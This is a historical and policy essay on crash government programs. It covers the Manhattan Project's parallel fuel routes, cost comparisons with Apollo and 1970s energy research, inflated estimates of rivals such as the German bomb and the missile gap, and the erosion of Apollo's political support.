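By the spring of 1942, scientists had several possible ways to make fuel for a bomb and did not know which would work. A committee under Conant recommended pursuing all of them if the urgency justified an all-out effort. In 1965 Conant stressed that condition. He said the scientists could judge the methods, but only the president could weigh the bomb against everything else the war required.

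Suppose each route works with probability p, independently of the others. All k routes fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 50 percent, the chance of at least one success is 50 percent with one route, 75 percent with two, 87.5 percent with three and about 94 percent with four. At these odds, each extra route adds half as much as the one before.

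Whether the fourth route is worth building depends on how much the government values success. Let V be that value and c the cost of a route. Adding a route to a program that already has k routes raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^k, so the new route is worth building if p(1 − p)^k × V is greater than c.

Suppose each route costs $100 million and has an independent 50% chance of success. If success is worth $300 million, the first route adds $150 million in expected value and the second only $75 million, so the government should build only one. If a foreign threat raises the value of success to $2 billion, the second route adds $500 million, the third $250 million and the fourth $125 million, so all four are worth building, but a fifth is not. At the lower value, the fourth route would have added less than $20 million, and it would have been fair to call it waste.

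A patient government could get the same 94 percent chance of success more cheaply by trying the routes one at a time and stopping when one worked. On average it would pay for fewer than two routes, or about $188 million instead of $400 million. But if each attempt took three years, the fourth would not finish until the twelfth year. Building all four at once costs about $212 million more on average but saves time, which matters a great deal if the government expects an enemy to have the same weapon in four years, and much less if there is no deadline.

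V is only what the government believes success is worth, so an exaggerated threat justifies the extra routes on paper just as well as a real one does.

The Manhattan Project's leaders did not do this calculation, as far as I know, but their choices followed its logic fairly closely. The scientific committee considered pursuing only the physicist Ernest Lawrence's method, which used magnets to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, but Conant talked its members out of it, according to Atomic Archive. In November 1942 the project's leaders canceled one method, the centrifuge, and took three others to full scale without first building pilot plants. Two of these, Lawrence's magnets and gaseous diffusion, separated uranium, and the third, an early nuclear reactor called the pile, made plutonium.

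Even a program with top priority could not easily pay for everything. OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, notes that building all four methods at full scale would have caused serious problems. Groves chose among them based on which could produce a bomb soonest.

The uranium and plutonium routes both worked. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, Groves (1945) told Stimson in April 1945 that either material could serve as the explosive. The project tested a plutonium bomb in July and used a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August. Even if one route was unnecessary in hindsight, nobody knew in 1942 which one they could skip.

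The 94 percent figure is too optimistic for a real program, because the routes are rarely independent. Both fuels depended on the idea that a fast chain reaction would make a usable explosion, and on Los Alamos to turn the fuel into a bomb. They also competed for the same workers, metals and managers, so speeding up one plant could slow down another.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that everything the routes have in common will work. If each route still has a 50 percent chance overall, it has a 62.5 percent chance once the shared parts work. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 69 percent with two routes, instead of 75, and 78 percent with four, instead of 94. Adding more routes can't raise that chance above 80 percent.

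According to Wellerstein, the fuel plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money and Los Alamos only 4 percent. The project therefore duplicated the expensive part of the work, but both fuels depended on one laboratory. Another fuel plant would not have helped if Los Alamos had failed to design a working bomb.

### How much the programs cost

Stine compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal research on energy technology, both in its best-funded years and over the whole period since the first oil shock. Costs are in 2008 dollars.

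| Program | Total cost | Average per year | Peak share of federal outlays | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of the economy at their peaks, but Apollo took more than twice the share of federal spending because federal spending was much larger relative to the economy during the Second World War.

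The Apollo row excludes the rest of NASA's spending. According to Stine, NASA received $4.5 billion in then-current dollars in fiscal 1966, when Apollo's funding peaked, and $3 billion of that went to Apollo. By her figures, NASA as a whole took about 3.3 percent of federal outlays that year. Using that share as the cost of the Moon landing would include NASA's science satellites and other work.

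### Energy research in the 1970s

Energy research seems like a good test of what money can do without a military rival. The oil embargo was a foreign threat, and from 1975 to 1980 the federal government spent as much per year on energy research as it had on Apollo, adjusted for inflation. Yet people generally consider that research less successful than Apollo or the bomb.

One explanation is that energy programs had conflicting goals, as Stine describes. A fuel made from American coal, for instance, might reduce imports but add to pollution. NASA could tell whether a design helped land someone on the Moon, but energy officials had no such simple test.

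The government also could not decide by itself whether the results would be used. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large fuel projects that private companies found too risky. It closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had shown little interest in it. Environmental objections and management problems also hurt it. Cheap oil removed much of the reason to buy a substitute. The Christian Science Monitor's *An Apollo program for US energy?* contrasts this with the older programs by pointing out that trips to the Moon did not have to compete with trips to Paris for customers.

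The innovation scholars Foray, Mowery and Nelson emphasize these differences most. Mowery and Nelson had already argued with Ben Martin, in a 2010 paper quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, that the success of the older programs "did not depend on the widespread adoption by individuals and firms" of many different technologies. On this view, a government that felt more urgency about energy could have spent more, but it would still have needed millions of people and companies to buy what its researchers developed.

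Energy research may have disappointed people because the country never treated it as urgently as the Manhattan Project or Apollo. At its peak, it took 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of the share that either of those programs took. If priority means putting a program ahead of other claims, share of GDP measures it better than dollars do, because it shows how much the country gave up.

The equal averages in Stine's table also make energy look closer to Apollo than it was. They compare energy's six best-funded years with all fourteen years of Apollo, including the small budgets at the beginning and end. Apollo's $3 billion in 1966 was roughly $15 billion in 2008 dollars, converted at the same rate as the program's total cost. That is about twice the $7 billion a year that energy averaged in its best years.

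In the 1970s, a lot of money, though less than Apollo had at its height, did not produce a comparable success. This does not show that urgency and money are useless without a clear goal, but I doubt that matching Apollo's share of GDP would have been enough. A larger budget could have paid for more synthetic fuel plants, but they would still have had to sell their fuel after the price of oil fell.

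The lack of a clear goal may also help explain why energy got a smaller share. When Groves asked for priority, he could name the machine, the factory and the date he needed it. Supporters of nuclear power, coal and solar power would each have asked for different things, and the government would have had to choose among them before giving any of them priority.

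## When the rival is weaker than believed

American leaders approved the atomic bomb program in 1942 partly because they thought Germany might be ahead. Germany never began a comparable program, but the Allies were not sure of this until the last months of the war in Europe.

Their fear was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and the German army took over uranium research as soon as the war began in September 1939. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was nearly three years before the US Army set up its own project, and until 1942 the Americans mostly described their work as catching up.

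In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb research at the University of Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He did not expect American bombs until a year after that. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. He asked for more effort to find out what they were doing. He also wanted a faster American program, and alarm about Germany helped him argue for one.

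### What Germany decided

In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army Ordnance Office judged that the uranium work it ran could not affect the war's outcome and handed the work to a civilian agency, the Reich Research Council, as the historian Mark Walker explains in a summary for the Deutsches Museum.

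Germany gave up the idea of a bomb after a meeting in June 1942. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told military officials there that he was skeptical, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. But he did not want to lose his funding, and Walker writes that he successfully argued for continuing the research on the grounds that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. The scientists also had reason to make their work sound important, because it kept them from being sent to the front. The possibility of an American bomb thus saved a small German research project but did not lead Germany to build factories.

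Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, cite an estimate that Germany spent about 10 million marks on its uranium project during the war. It spent 2 billion on the V-2 rocket, 200 times as much. They calculate that 2 billion marks was about as large a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project's $2 billion was on the American one. On that basis, the nearly $8 million spent on electricity for a single uranium plant at Oak Ridge was almost as large an expense as the whole German project.

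Historians still argue about what the German scientists were trying to do. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, calls the project a nuclear weapons program and says the scientists knew what they were doing. Popp and colleagues think no bomb program ever started. They point out that a February 1942 army report summarizing 140 secret papers did not mention the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the reaction that makes a uranium bomb explode. Nobody in Germany had written anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum that started the British work. Both sides agree that the German state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required.

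They differ more on how close the two countries were in early 1942. Walker considers the two programs comparable until that summer, which would make Compton's fear reasonable. Popp and colleagues agree that both countries' reactor experiments had reached a similar stage by then, but argue that the Americans were using far more material and had a much better idea of how a bomb would work.

After the war, Heisenberg wrote that his last experimental reactor, built in April 1945, had needed only a little more uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Park and colleagues tested his claim by measuring surviving uranium cubes and building a computer model of the reactor. They found that it needed about twice as much uranium and more than twice as much heavy water, the liquid that slowed its neutrons. Germany did not have enough of either. Graphite could have replaced the heavy water, but German graphite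 contained too much boron. Without a working reactor, Germany could not make plutonium for a bomb.

Popp and colleagues think Germany might barely have managed to build a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out program by about mid-1940. Park and colleagues' result does not quite rule this out, because they calculated what was possible with the materials Germany actually had. But it was too late for such a program by the time Compton wrote his warning.

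### What the Allies found out

Some of the evidence that Germany had no large bomb project was in its scientific journals. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and many of these scientists were people a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls read the German journals for the British in the first years of the war, found no sign of a large project, and called his findings reassuring "on the whole".

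By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that German work on an atomic bomb was making no real progress. The British had a source inside Germany, a chemist at a scientific publishing house, and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements. They told the Americans, but in January 1944 General Groves replied that the evidence was indirect and negative, and that he could not accept it as final while real possibilities of error remained. He first wanted explanations for Germany's plentiful uranium ore and its scientists' early interest in the problem.

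Groves had a point, because failing to find a secret factory does not prove that there isn't one. Analysts also had to piece together fragments of intelligence from many sources, as Preston (2017) describes. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, read a newly published German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind. He warned that they might have published it to mislead the Allies.

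Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear work. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, had been a professor. His papers described a small research effort. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientific work, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. He still wanted confirmation, and got it the following spring when the Allies seized the laboratories and arrested the scientists.

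### Why the Manhattan Project continued

The project's leaders had begun to change their explanation before Strasbourg. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told congressional leaders that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in a serious race and that Germany was probably ahead at the beginning. In June 1943 Bush had already discussed with Roosevelt the possible use of the bomb against Japan.

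By late 1944 the government had built most of the expensive plants, and the United States was still at war with Japan. Popp and colleagues write that the project had become too large to stop.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, is the only scientist known to have left because of the news about Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from an article he published in 1985, he remembers a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. He was also starting to doubt that Germany would get the bomb first, since the Americans were taking so long even with all their resources. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for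 Britain on Christmas Eve.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, finds the account of Groves's remark believable but a little "too perfect". In a comment on that post, Groves's biographer Stan Norris notes that Groves did visit Los Alamos that March. Rotblat stayed for another eight months, so the remark probably mattered less to his decision to leave than the news about Germany.

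Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, has argued that Rotblat was also pushed out, according to Wellerstein. The Americans and British were quarreling over French scientists in the project who wanted to see their old chief in Paris, who was a Communist. The head of the British team could simplify matters by sending away everyone who was not British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls the departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version but no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with his account.

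One remembered remark from a dinner is weak evidence of why the United States was building the bomb, and the behavior of everyone else at Los Alamos is more informative. Many of the scientists had joined mainly because of Germany, and almost all of them stayed. When Rotblat later asked some of them why, they most often said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Some may not have known the news about Germany, since Norris says Groves tried to keep it from spreading so that people would keep working. Los Alamos's security chief also made Rotblat promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

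### The missile gap

The false alarm over Soviet missiles followed a similar course. American strategists feared that Soviet intercontinental missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither Report, which recommended increasing the first American force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600.

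Forecasts of Soviet strength were highest in the summer of 1958. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, recalled them in a memoir quoted in *Are you really in a race?*. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles, possibly as early as 1959 if they hurried, and thousands more in the 1960s.

The official estimates then fell. In February 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. In June 1961 it put the number at 50 to 100. By September, analysts had cut it to between 10 and 25 after studying photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, which had covered most of the places where the Soviets could have based large missiles. Ellsberg remembered a figure of four, which is probably closer to the number actually ready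 to fire. By his count, the United States had about forty.

By the time of the September estimate, the United States had already committed to a much larger force. In March 1961 President Kennedy had asked Congress to pay for 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of 19, and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. Orders kept growing after satellite photographs had confirmed this, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines.

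Belfield estimates that the mistaken belief in a missile gap brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. That seems too high. Eisenhower had given the missile program the highest national priority in September 1955, two years before Sputnik, so the belief cannot have started the program. It probably made the American force larger and hurried its deployment, but it can't fully explain the force's final size, because Kennedy's officials set that after they knew the gap didn't exist.

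### Why governments overestimate

Secrecy helped cause both mistakes. Germany kept its work secret, which hid how little it was doing. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev went further and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", because a pretended force could frighten the Americans almost as well as a real one. American officials classified the correction above Top Secret, so people who had heard about the gap for years were not told that it had disappeared. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, finally announced in a speech that the United States was far ahead.

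Good intelligence also tends to arrive late, after officials have already had to make decisions. Goudsmit could read von Weizsäcker's papers only after Allied troops had captured Strasbourg, and analysts could count missile bases across the Soviet Union only after engineers had made a camera work in orbit.

An official who underestimates an enemy may be responsible for a catastrophe, while overestimating it usually just wastes money, and often nobody finds out. Groves would have been discredited if he had stopped worrying in January 1944 and a German atomic bomb had then fallen on London, whereas continuing to worry carried little risk for him. A cautious official in his position will lean toward the high estimate even if he has no personal interest in a larger program.

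Many officials have an interest in overstating a rival's strength. The Air Force, which would get most of the new missiles, made the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force. The Army and Navy thought the number was much lower, but they competed with the Air Force for money, so a low estimate suited them too. Missile makers stood to gain orders, and Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Belfield notes that historians still do not know how much Kennedy believed in it.

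Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger or nearer than the available evidence supports. Someone who reports weak evidence accurately and turns out to be wrong has made an honest mistake instead. Compton's memo is a borderline case because he said the German threat was more imminent than people had supposed, despite having learned nothing new about Germany, but he also made his main assumption clear. A politician who kept quoting the highest estimate after seeing the lower ones would be a much clearer case of threat inflation.

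The Soviet Union made a similar mistake in the 1970s. President Nixon had shut down the American biological weapons program, but the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would secretly keep its weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. Partly for that reason, it broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons program in history, which lasted for years.

### When a small chance is enough

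Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a crash program. Let p be the probability that a rival is close to winning, L the loss if it wins, and C the full cost of the program, including the risks it creates. If the program would prevent the loss, starting it is rational when pL is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose a program costs $5 billion and a rival's victory would cost $50 billion. The government should build the program if the rival's chance of winning without it is above 10 percent. At first the government puts that chance at 30 percent, so the expected loss is $15 billion and it builds. If better intelligence had lowered the estimate to 5 percent, the expected loss would have been $2.5 billion, and the government should not have built the program.

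If a rival's victory would cost $1 trillion, the government should build whenever p is above 0.5 percent. The same intelligence lowers the expected loss from $300 billion to $50 billion, which is still ten times the cost of the program. The government should stop only if its intelligence service is more than 99.5 percent sure that the rival is not close, and the service can rarely be that sure about something it has failed to find. Groves's reply to the British fits this reasoning well, since he thought a German bomb unlikely but kept building.

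Evidence that arrives after the program starts has even less effect, because the government can save only the money it has not yet spent. If $4 billion of the $5 billion is gone, the government should finish the program unless p is below 2 percent, even with the smaller loss of $50 billion. A 5 percent chance would therefore be enough to justify continuing the program, although it would not have been enough to justify starting it.

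This argument can justify almost anything if L is large enough. Its weak point is C, which treats the program's own dangers as a modest fixed sum, while L can be catastrophically large. Suppose the program has a probability q of leading to a disaster as bad as the rival's victory, for example by starting an arms race that ends in nuclear war. If M is the program's cost in money, the government should build only if pL > M + qL, or equivalently p > q + M/L.

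If the loss (L) is $1 trillion, the program costs $5 billion and its chance of causing the disaster itself (q) is 3 percent, p has to be above 3.5 percent to justify building. The first estimate of 30 percent still meets that threshold, but intelligence that lowered p to 2 percent would justify stopping. Making L larger no longer changes much, because p still has to be greater than q. Evidence about the rival therefore matters again once the government admits that its own program might cause a disaster of the same size.

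Nobody could have given a reliable value for q in 1942. Some of the scientists did worry about it by July 1945, when Leo Szilard and about seventy others signed a petition over the use of the bomb, warning that if rival powers gained uncontrolled possession of such weapons, American cities would be in continuous danger of sudden destruction.

### Should the scientists have checked?

Belfield concludes that scientists should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support or join a sprint themselves. One reader objected that this was hindsight. In 1941 it was possible that Hitler would get atomic bombs first, and waiting for certainty might have let him. Belfield largely agrees, and thinks the scientists were arguably right to join given what they knew, though wrong about the facts.

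The reader's objection is sound, and it means Belfield's rule is too strict for a case like 1941. If the loss is very large and time is short, a government can't wait until it is highly confident that the rival is racing. It might reasonably start building at p = 10 percent, even though the rival is probably not racing.

His examples also don't show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. Another reader pointed out that he had chosen two cases that fit and passed quickly over others, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it needed only four years. Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to measure which mistake is more common. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) makes the same case more carefully, granting that some sprints are justified and calling for energetic intelligence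 work and sober judgment of what it finds.

Checking is still worth a lot of money. In the example above, p is 30 percent, so there is a 70 percent chance that the rival is not close and the $5 billion program is unnecessary. A reliable answer before the start would therefore be worth up to $3.5 billion, far more than it costs to employ a few spies and physicists. A government that cannot wait for the answer can build and investigate at the same time.

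The Americans were rather late to investigate the German bomb. Groves did not set up his own group to do it until late 1943, more than a year after Compton had asked for better intelligence. The intelligence, when it came, had no effect on the program. In his reply to the first reader, Belfield found it striking that neither the news of 1944 nor the news of 1961 stopped the American buildup. This is a stronger criticism than his complaint about the start. It was reasonable to begin the bomb as insurance against Germany. But nobody had arranged for the government to reconsider if Germany turned out to have nothing, and by then the project had other purposes.

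### Making a rival

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Both can end up in more danger, even if neither wanted to attack. The American bomb made the Soviet Union feel less safe, and the Soviets responded by building their own.

The Soviet Union had begun a small atomic project during the war, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Spies in Britain and the United States had told Soviet intelligence a good deal about the Manhattan Project, but Joseph Stalin gave Kurchatov far fewer resources than the American project had. On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Harry Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. On 20 August, the Soviet government turned Kurchatov's project into a crash program, setting up a special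 committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's security apparatus, with authority to take whatever people and materials the project needed.

The Manhattan Project also helped the Soviets technically. Klaus Fuchs, who had studied German physics papers for the British in 1941 and 1942 and later worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

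The United States built the bomb for fear of a German program that did not exist, and this sped up the Soviet program. Kurchatov was already working on a Soviet bomb before Hiroshima, and Stalin would probably have wanted one eventually even if the United States had never used its own. But Hiroshima showed Stalin that the weapon worked and that only the Americans had it, and his government changed its priorities within two weeks.

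The missile gap had similar consequences, though Belfield, following Ellsberg, somewhat overstates them. He describes the largest nuclear test ever, on 30 October 1961, as an immediate response to Gilpatric's speech nine days earlier, but Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October. The American buildup probably mattered more than the speech. In 1962 Khrushchev tried to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles by putting shorter-range ones in Cuba. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began to build intercontinental missiles in large numbers, and by the early 1970s it had more of them than the United States.

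## How support for Apollo declined

The American bomb and missile programs continued after the threats that had prompted them turned out to be small. Apollo had a real rival throughout, yet its political support was weakening by 1963, when most of the work remained.

### The autumn of 1963

On 18 September 1963, President Kennedy and NASA head James Webb spent 46 minutes in the Oval Office discussing how to defend the Moon program. Kennedy recorded the conversation, and the JFK Library (2011) released the tape.

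Time reported that summer that former President Eisenhower had said anybody who would spend $40 billion on a race to the Moon for national prestige was "nuts". Republicans in Congress asked what Apollo did for national security, and some scientists wanted cheaper, uncrewed flights.

Ten months earlier, Kennedy had pressed Webb to put the Moon ahead of everything else. Now he told Webb that instruments could collect most of the scientific results, and that putting a man on the Moon "really is a stunt" and not worth so many billions. He may partly have been rehearsing critics' arguments, because he went on to discuss how to answer them.

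The timing was also bad for Kennedy. Project Mercury had made its last flight in May, and NASA did not expect to begin the next series, Gemini, until late 1964, so he would have to defend the program in an election year with nothing new to show for it. He asked Webb whether the landing would happen during his presidency if he won a second term, and Webb said it would not. Kennedy thought space had "lost a lot of its glamour". The alarm over Gagarin's flight two years earlier had worn off, and he could see that probably only another "tremendous feat" by the Russians would revive interest.

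Kennedy's solution was to put "a national security rather than a prestige label" on Apollo. Webb was willing to argue that all of NASA's work had direct or indirect military uses, but he reported that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara would not support the claim. A White House review ended on 30 November, eight days after Kennedy's assassination, with a decision to continue Apollo as planned and keep its stated purpose.

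Logsdon listened to the whole recording several times and concludes in *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (The Space Review, 2011) that Kennedy was looking for a way to keep the program going, though the published excerpts alone could suggest that he wanted to abandon the landing. Near the end of the meeting Kennedy said, "We've got to hold this thing." He became enthusiastic again on 16 November, when he visited Cape Canaveral and learned that the United States was about to overtake the Soviet Union in the weight it could lift into space.

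Two days after the meeting with Webb, Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union consider going to the Moon together. He had told the Soviet ambassador in August that he would be interested in a joint effort, and had mentioned it to Webb on 18 September. A journalist's claim, repeated in the Harvard Crimson (1963), a student newspaper, that the White House had thought of the idea only the day before the speech was therefore wrong. Khrushchev gave an ambiguous but fairly positive answer on 1 November. On 12 November Kennedy told Webb to prepare specific proposals, but he was assassinated ten days later.

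The offer confused Kennedy's allies in Congress, who had been defending Apollo as a race. Kennedy wrote to the House subcommittee in charge of NASA's budget that the program's priority had not changed. When Khrushchev said the Soviet Union was not trying to put a man on the Moon, the administration called it a trick to slow the Americans down, and Kennedy said the United States would continue anyway.

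On 10 October the House voted 302 to 32 to give NASA $5.1 billion, $612 million less than Kennedy had requested. Lambright thinks Kennedy's United Nations speech helped the critics, but it can explain only part of the cut. Two weeks before the speech, Congress had already set a limit $361 million below the request in the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, 1964* (1963), dated 6 September.

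Congress was also cutting a request for a very large increase, and NASA still received 39 percent more than the year before. Webb had warned Kennedy that a budget of about $5.15 billion would delay the landing by at least a year, and The Harvard Crimson expected the cut to cripple the schedule. NASA got slightly less than $5.15 billion and still landed five months before the decade ended. But Webb became more cautious. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, in the spring of 1964 he would tell Congress only that a landing within the decade was possible if everything went well.

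Kennedy's death protected the program for a while, because Apollo became a memorial to him and much of the criticism subsided. Even so, on 24 June 1964 the Senate only narrowly rejected Senator William Fulbright's amendment to cut Apollo by 10 percent. The vote was 42 to 38, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 414*, so the amendment would have passed if three opponents had changed sides.

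### What Americans told pollsters

Polls from the time rarely showed majority support for Apollo, although many people now remember the whole country being behind it (Launius, 2003, *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*). Pollsters repeatedly asked whether people would favor or oppose "government spending to send astronauts to the Moon", and more than half were in favor only once, in October 1965. More than half thought Apollo was worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53 percent did.

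The table also includes polls from other collections. The 1961 figures come from Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025), the 1967 figures from a review of Roper Center archives published in HuffPost, and the 1964 and 1970 figures from the magazine *The New Atlantis*.

| Date | Question | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 (Gallup) | Kennedy's plan to land a man on the Moon | 33% | 58% |
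| 1964 | Should the country "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon? | 26% | 66% ("not too important") |
| October 1965 | Should the government pay to send astronauts to the Moon? | over half | under half |
| 1967 (Harris) | Is the space program worth $4 billion a year? | about a third | 54% |
| 1967 (Harris) | Landing a man on the Moon, with no price mentioned | 43% | 46% |
| July 1969 | Was Apollo worth the cost? | 53% | under half |
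| April 1970 (Harris) | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% | 56% |

Poll answers about the space program depended heavily on the wording. The New Atlantis notes that in Gallup's 1961 poll the program was about twice as popular when the question left out the cost. Launius cites a survey from the summer of 1965 in which only a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget, although in other polls through the decade 45 to 60 percent thought the government was spending too much on space.

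Space also did badly when people had to choose among priorities. In 1965, a good year for the program, Harris listed other uses for the $4 billion, and 51 to 58 percent preferred each one to space. One of these was removing salt from seawater, which Kennedy had compared with the space budget in 1962. When people picked the government's top three priorities that year, only 4 percent included reaching the Moon before Russia.

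In 1967 Harris also asked whether people would want to continue the space program at the same rate if the Russians were not in space, and 60 percent said they would oppose it. HuffPost treats this as evidence that competition built support. The New Atlantis compares it with the 54 percent who already thought the program was not worth the money, and concludes from the difference of about six points that the rivalry helped only slightly. That comparison probably understates the effect, because the question about value mentioned the price and the one about Russia did not. The difference grows to fourteen points if the 60 percent is compared with the 46 percent who opposed the landing when no price was mentioned, though that question was about the landing and not the whole space program. Either way, the rivalry changed some people's minds, but most of the opponents would have been against the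 program anyway.

Gagarin's flight alarmed Americans, but wanting to catch up with the Soviets did not necessarily mean wanting to pay for a Moon landing. Opposition was 58 percent in one 1961 poll, 54 percent in 1967 and 56 percent in 1970. The questions differed, so small changes mean little, but the polls show no sign of a collapse in public support. Over the same period, NASA's budget grew more than fivefold and then fell by over a quarter.

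Apollo therefore needed the public's acceptance more than its enthusiasm. People could enjoy the landings and still resent the cost. In a 1971 Harris poll cited by the Pew Research Center, 81 percent agreed that nothing could equal watching astronauts walk on the Moon live on television. Most of the popularity that people now remember came later. According to Scientific American, the share who thought the landing had been worth the cost rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 77 percent in 1989.

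### Webb's coalition

In 1961 Webb had begun building support that could outlast the public's excitement. Before the end of that year, Lambright writes, NASA had awarded contracts for the three stages of the Moon rocket to Boeing, North American and Douglas, for the spacecraft to North American, and for the guidance system to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. NASA spent 90 to 95 percent of Apollo's money outside the government. At the peak, about 400,000 people worked for NASA, its contractors or its university partners, and their employers and members of Congress had reasons to defend Apollo whatever the Soviet Union did.

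Albert Thomas, the Houston congressman who oversaw NASA's budget, was the most useful of these allies. He and Webb worked closely in 1963 to prevent deeper cuts.

Webb also courted the universities. Critics complained that NASA was taking scientists and engineers away from other important work, so he set up a program of doctoral fellowships to train more. The program also gave universities a reason to support an agency that many of their scientists distrusted. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, one astronomer reportedly told a senator that the space program was becoming "an engineering binge instead of a scientific project".

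Spreading money around the country caused political trouble. Time reported suspicions that Vice President Lyndon Johnson had influenced the choice of Houston for NASA's new spaceflight center. NASA's plan for an electronics center near Boston would help Senator Edward Kennedy keep a campaign promise to "do more for Massachusetts", and the House space committee demanded a detailed justification for it.

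After Johnson became president, Webb had to fit Apollo into the Great Society, Johnson's program of domestic reform. He argued that it already fit, because space spending brought technology, education and jobs to regions that needed them. Johnson was delighted and told other agencies to treat NASA's university program as a model. From 1965 to 1966, NASA also flew a series of successful Gemini missions on live television. By then Apollo's supporters included people who wanted contracts, fellowships or a presidential success, as well as people who wanted to beat the Soviets.

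In January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts during a test on the launch pad. Johnson let NASA investigate itself first, and Congress agreed to wait. The investigators blamed NASA and North American for poor engineering and carelessness. Members of Congress then learned that in 1965 Apollo's director, General Sam Phillips, had written a harsh report on North American's work. Webb had not known about the report. He was evasive at the hearings because he did not want legislators managing his contractor, and some members of Congress tried to force him out.

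The coalition stayed together. Margaret Chase Smith, the most influential Republican on the Senate space committee, continued to support Webb, and the astronaut Frank Borman testified that the crews trusted NASA's managers. The inquiry faded by the summer, and in November the first flight of the complete Moon rocket succeeded. Lambright thinks Webb saved Apollo but used up much of his credibility in doing so.

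Later in 1967 Congress cut NASA's request by about 10 percent, the first cut that large since 1963. *Congressional Support*, a paper in Richard Nixon's presidential library, lists the programs that lost money, all of them new: Apollo Applications, which would have used Apollo's rockets and spacecraft for other missions; a nuclear rocket engine called NERVA; and Voyager, a planned series of robotic missions to Mars. The paper describes congressional support in the 1960s as strong and sustained, which is fair for Apollo after 1964 but greatly overstates support for anything meant to follow it.

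Johnson had also been putting off decisions about what would follow Apollo. In late 1966 he accepted a modest version of Apollo Applications to keep the production lines open until a president could choose something larger, such as a space station or a trip to Mars. Lambright partly blames NASA's success, because the program seemed to be going so well that Johnson and Congress grew complacent. They kept paying for the landing but felt no urgency about projects that needed money years in advance.

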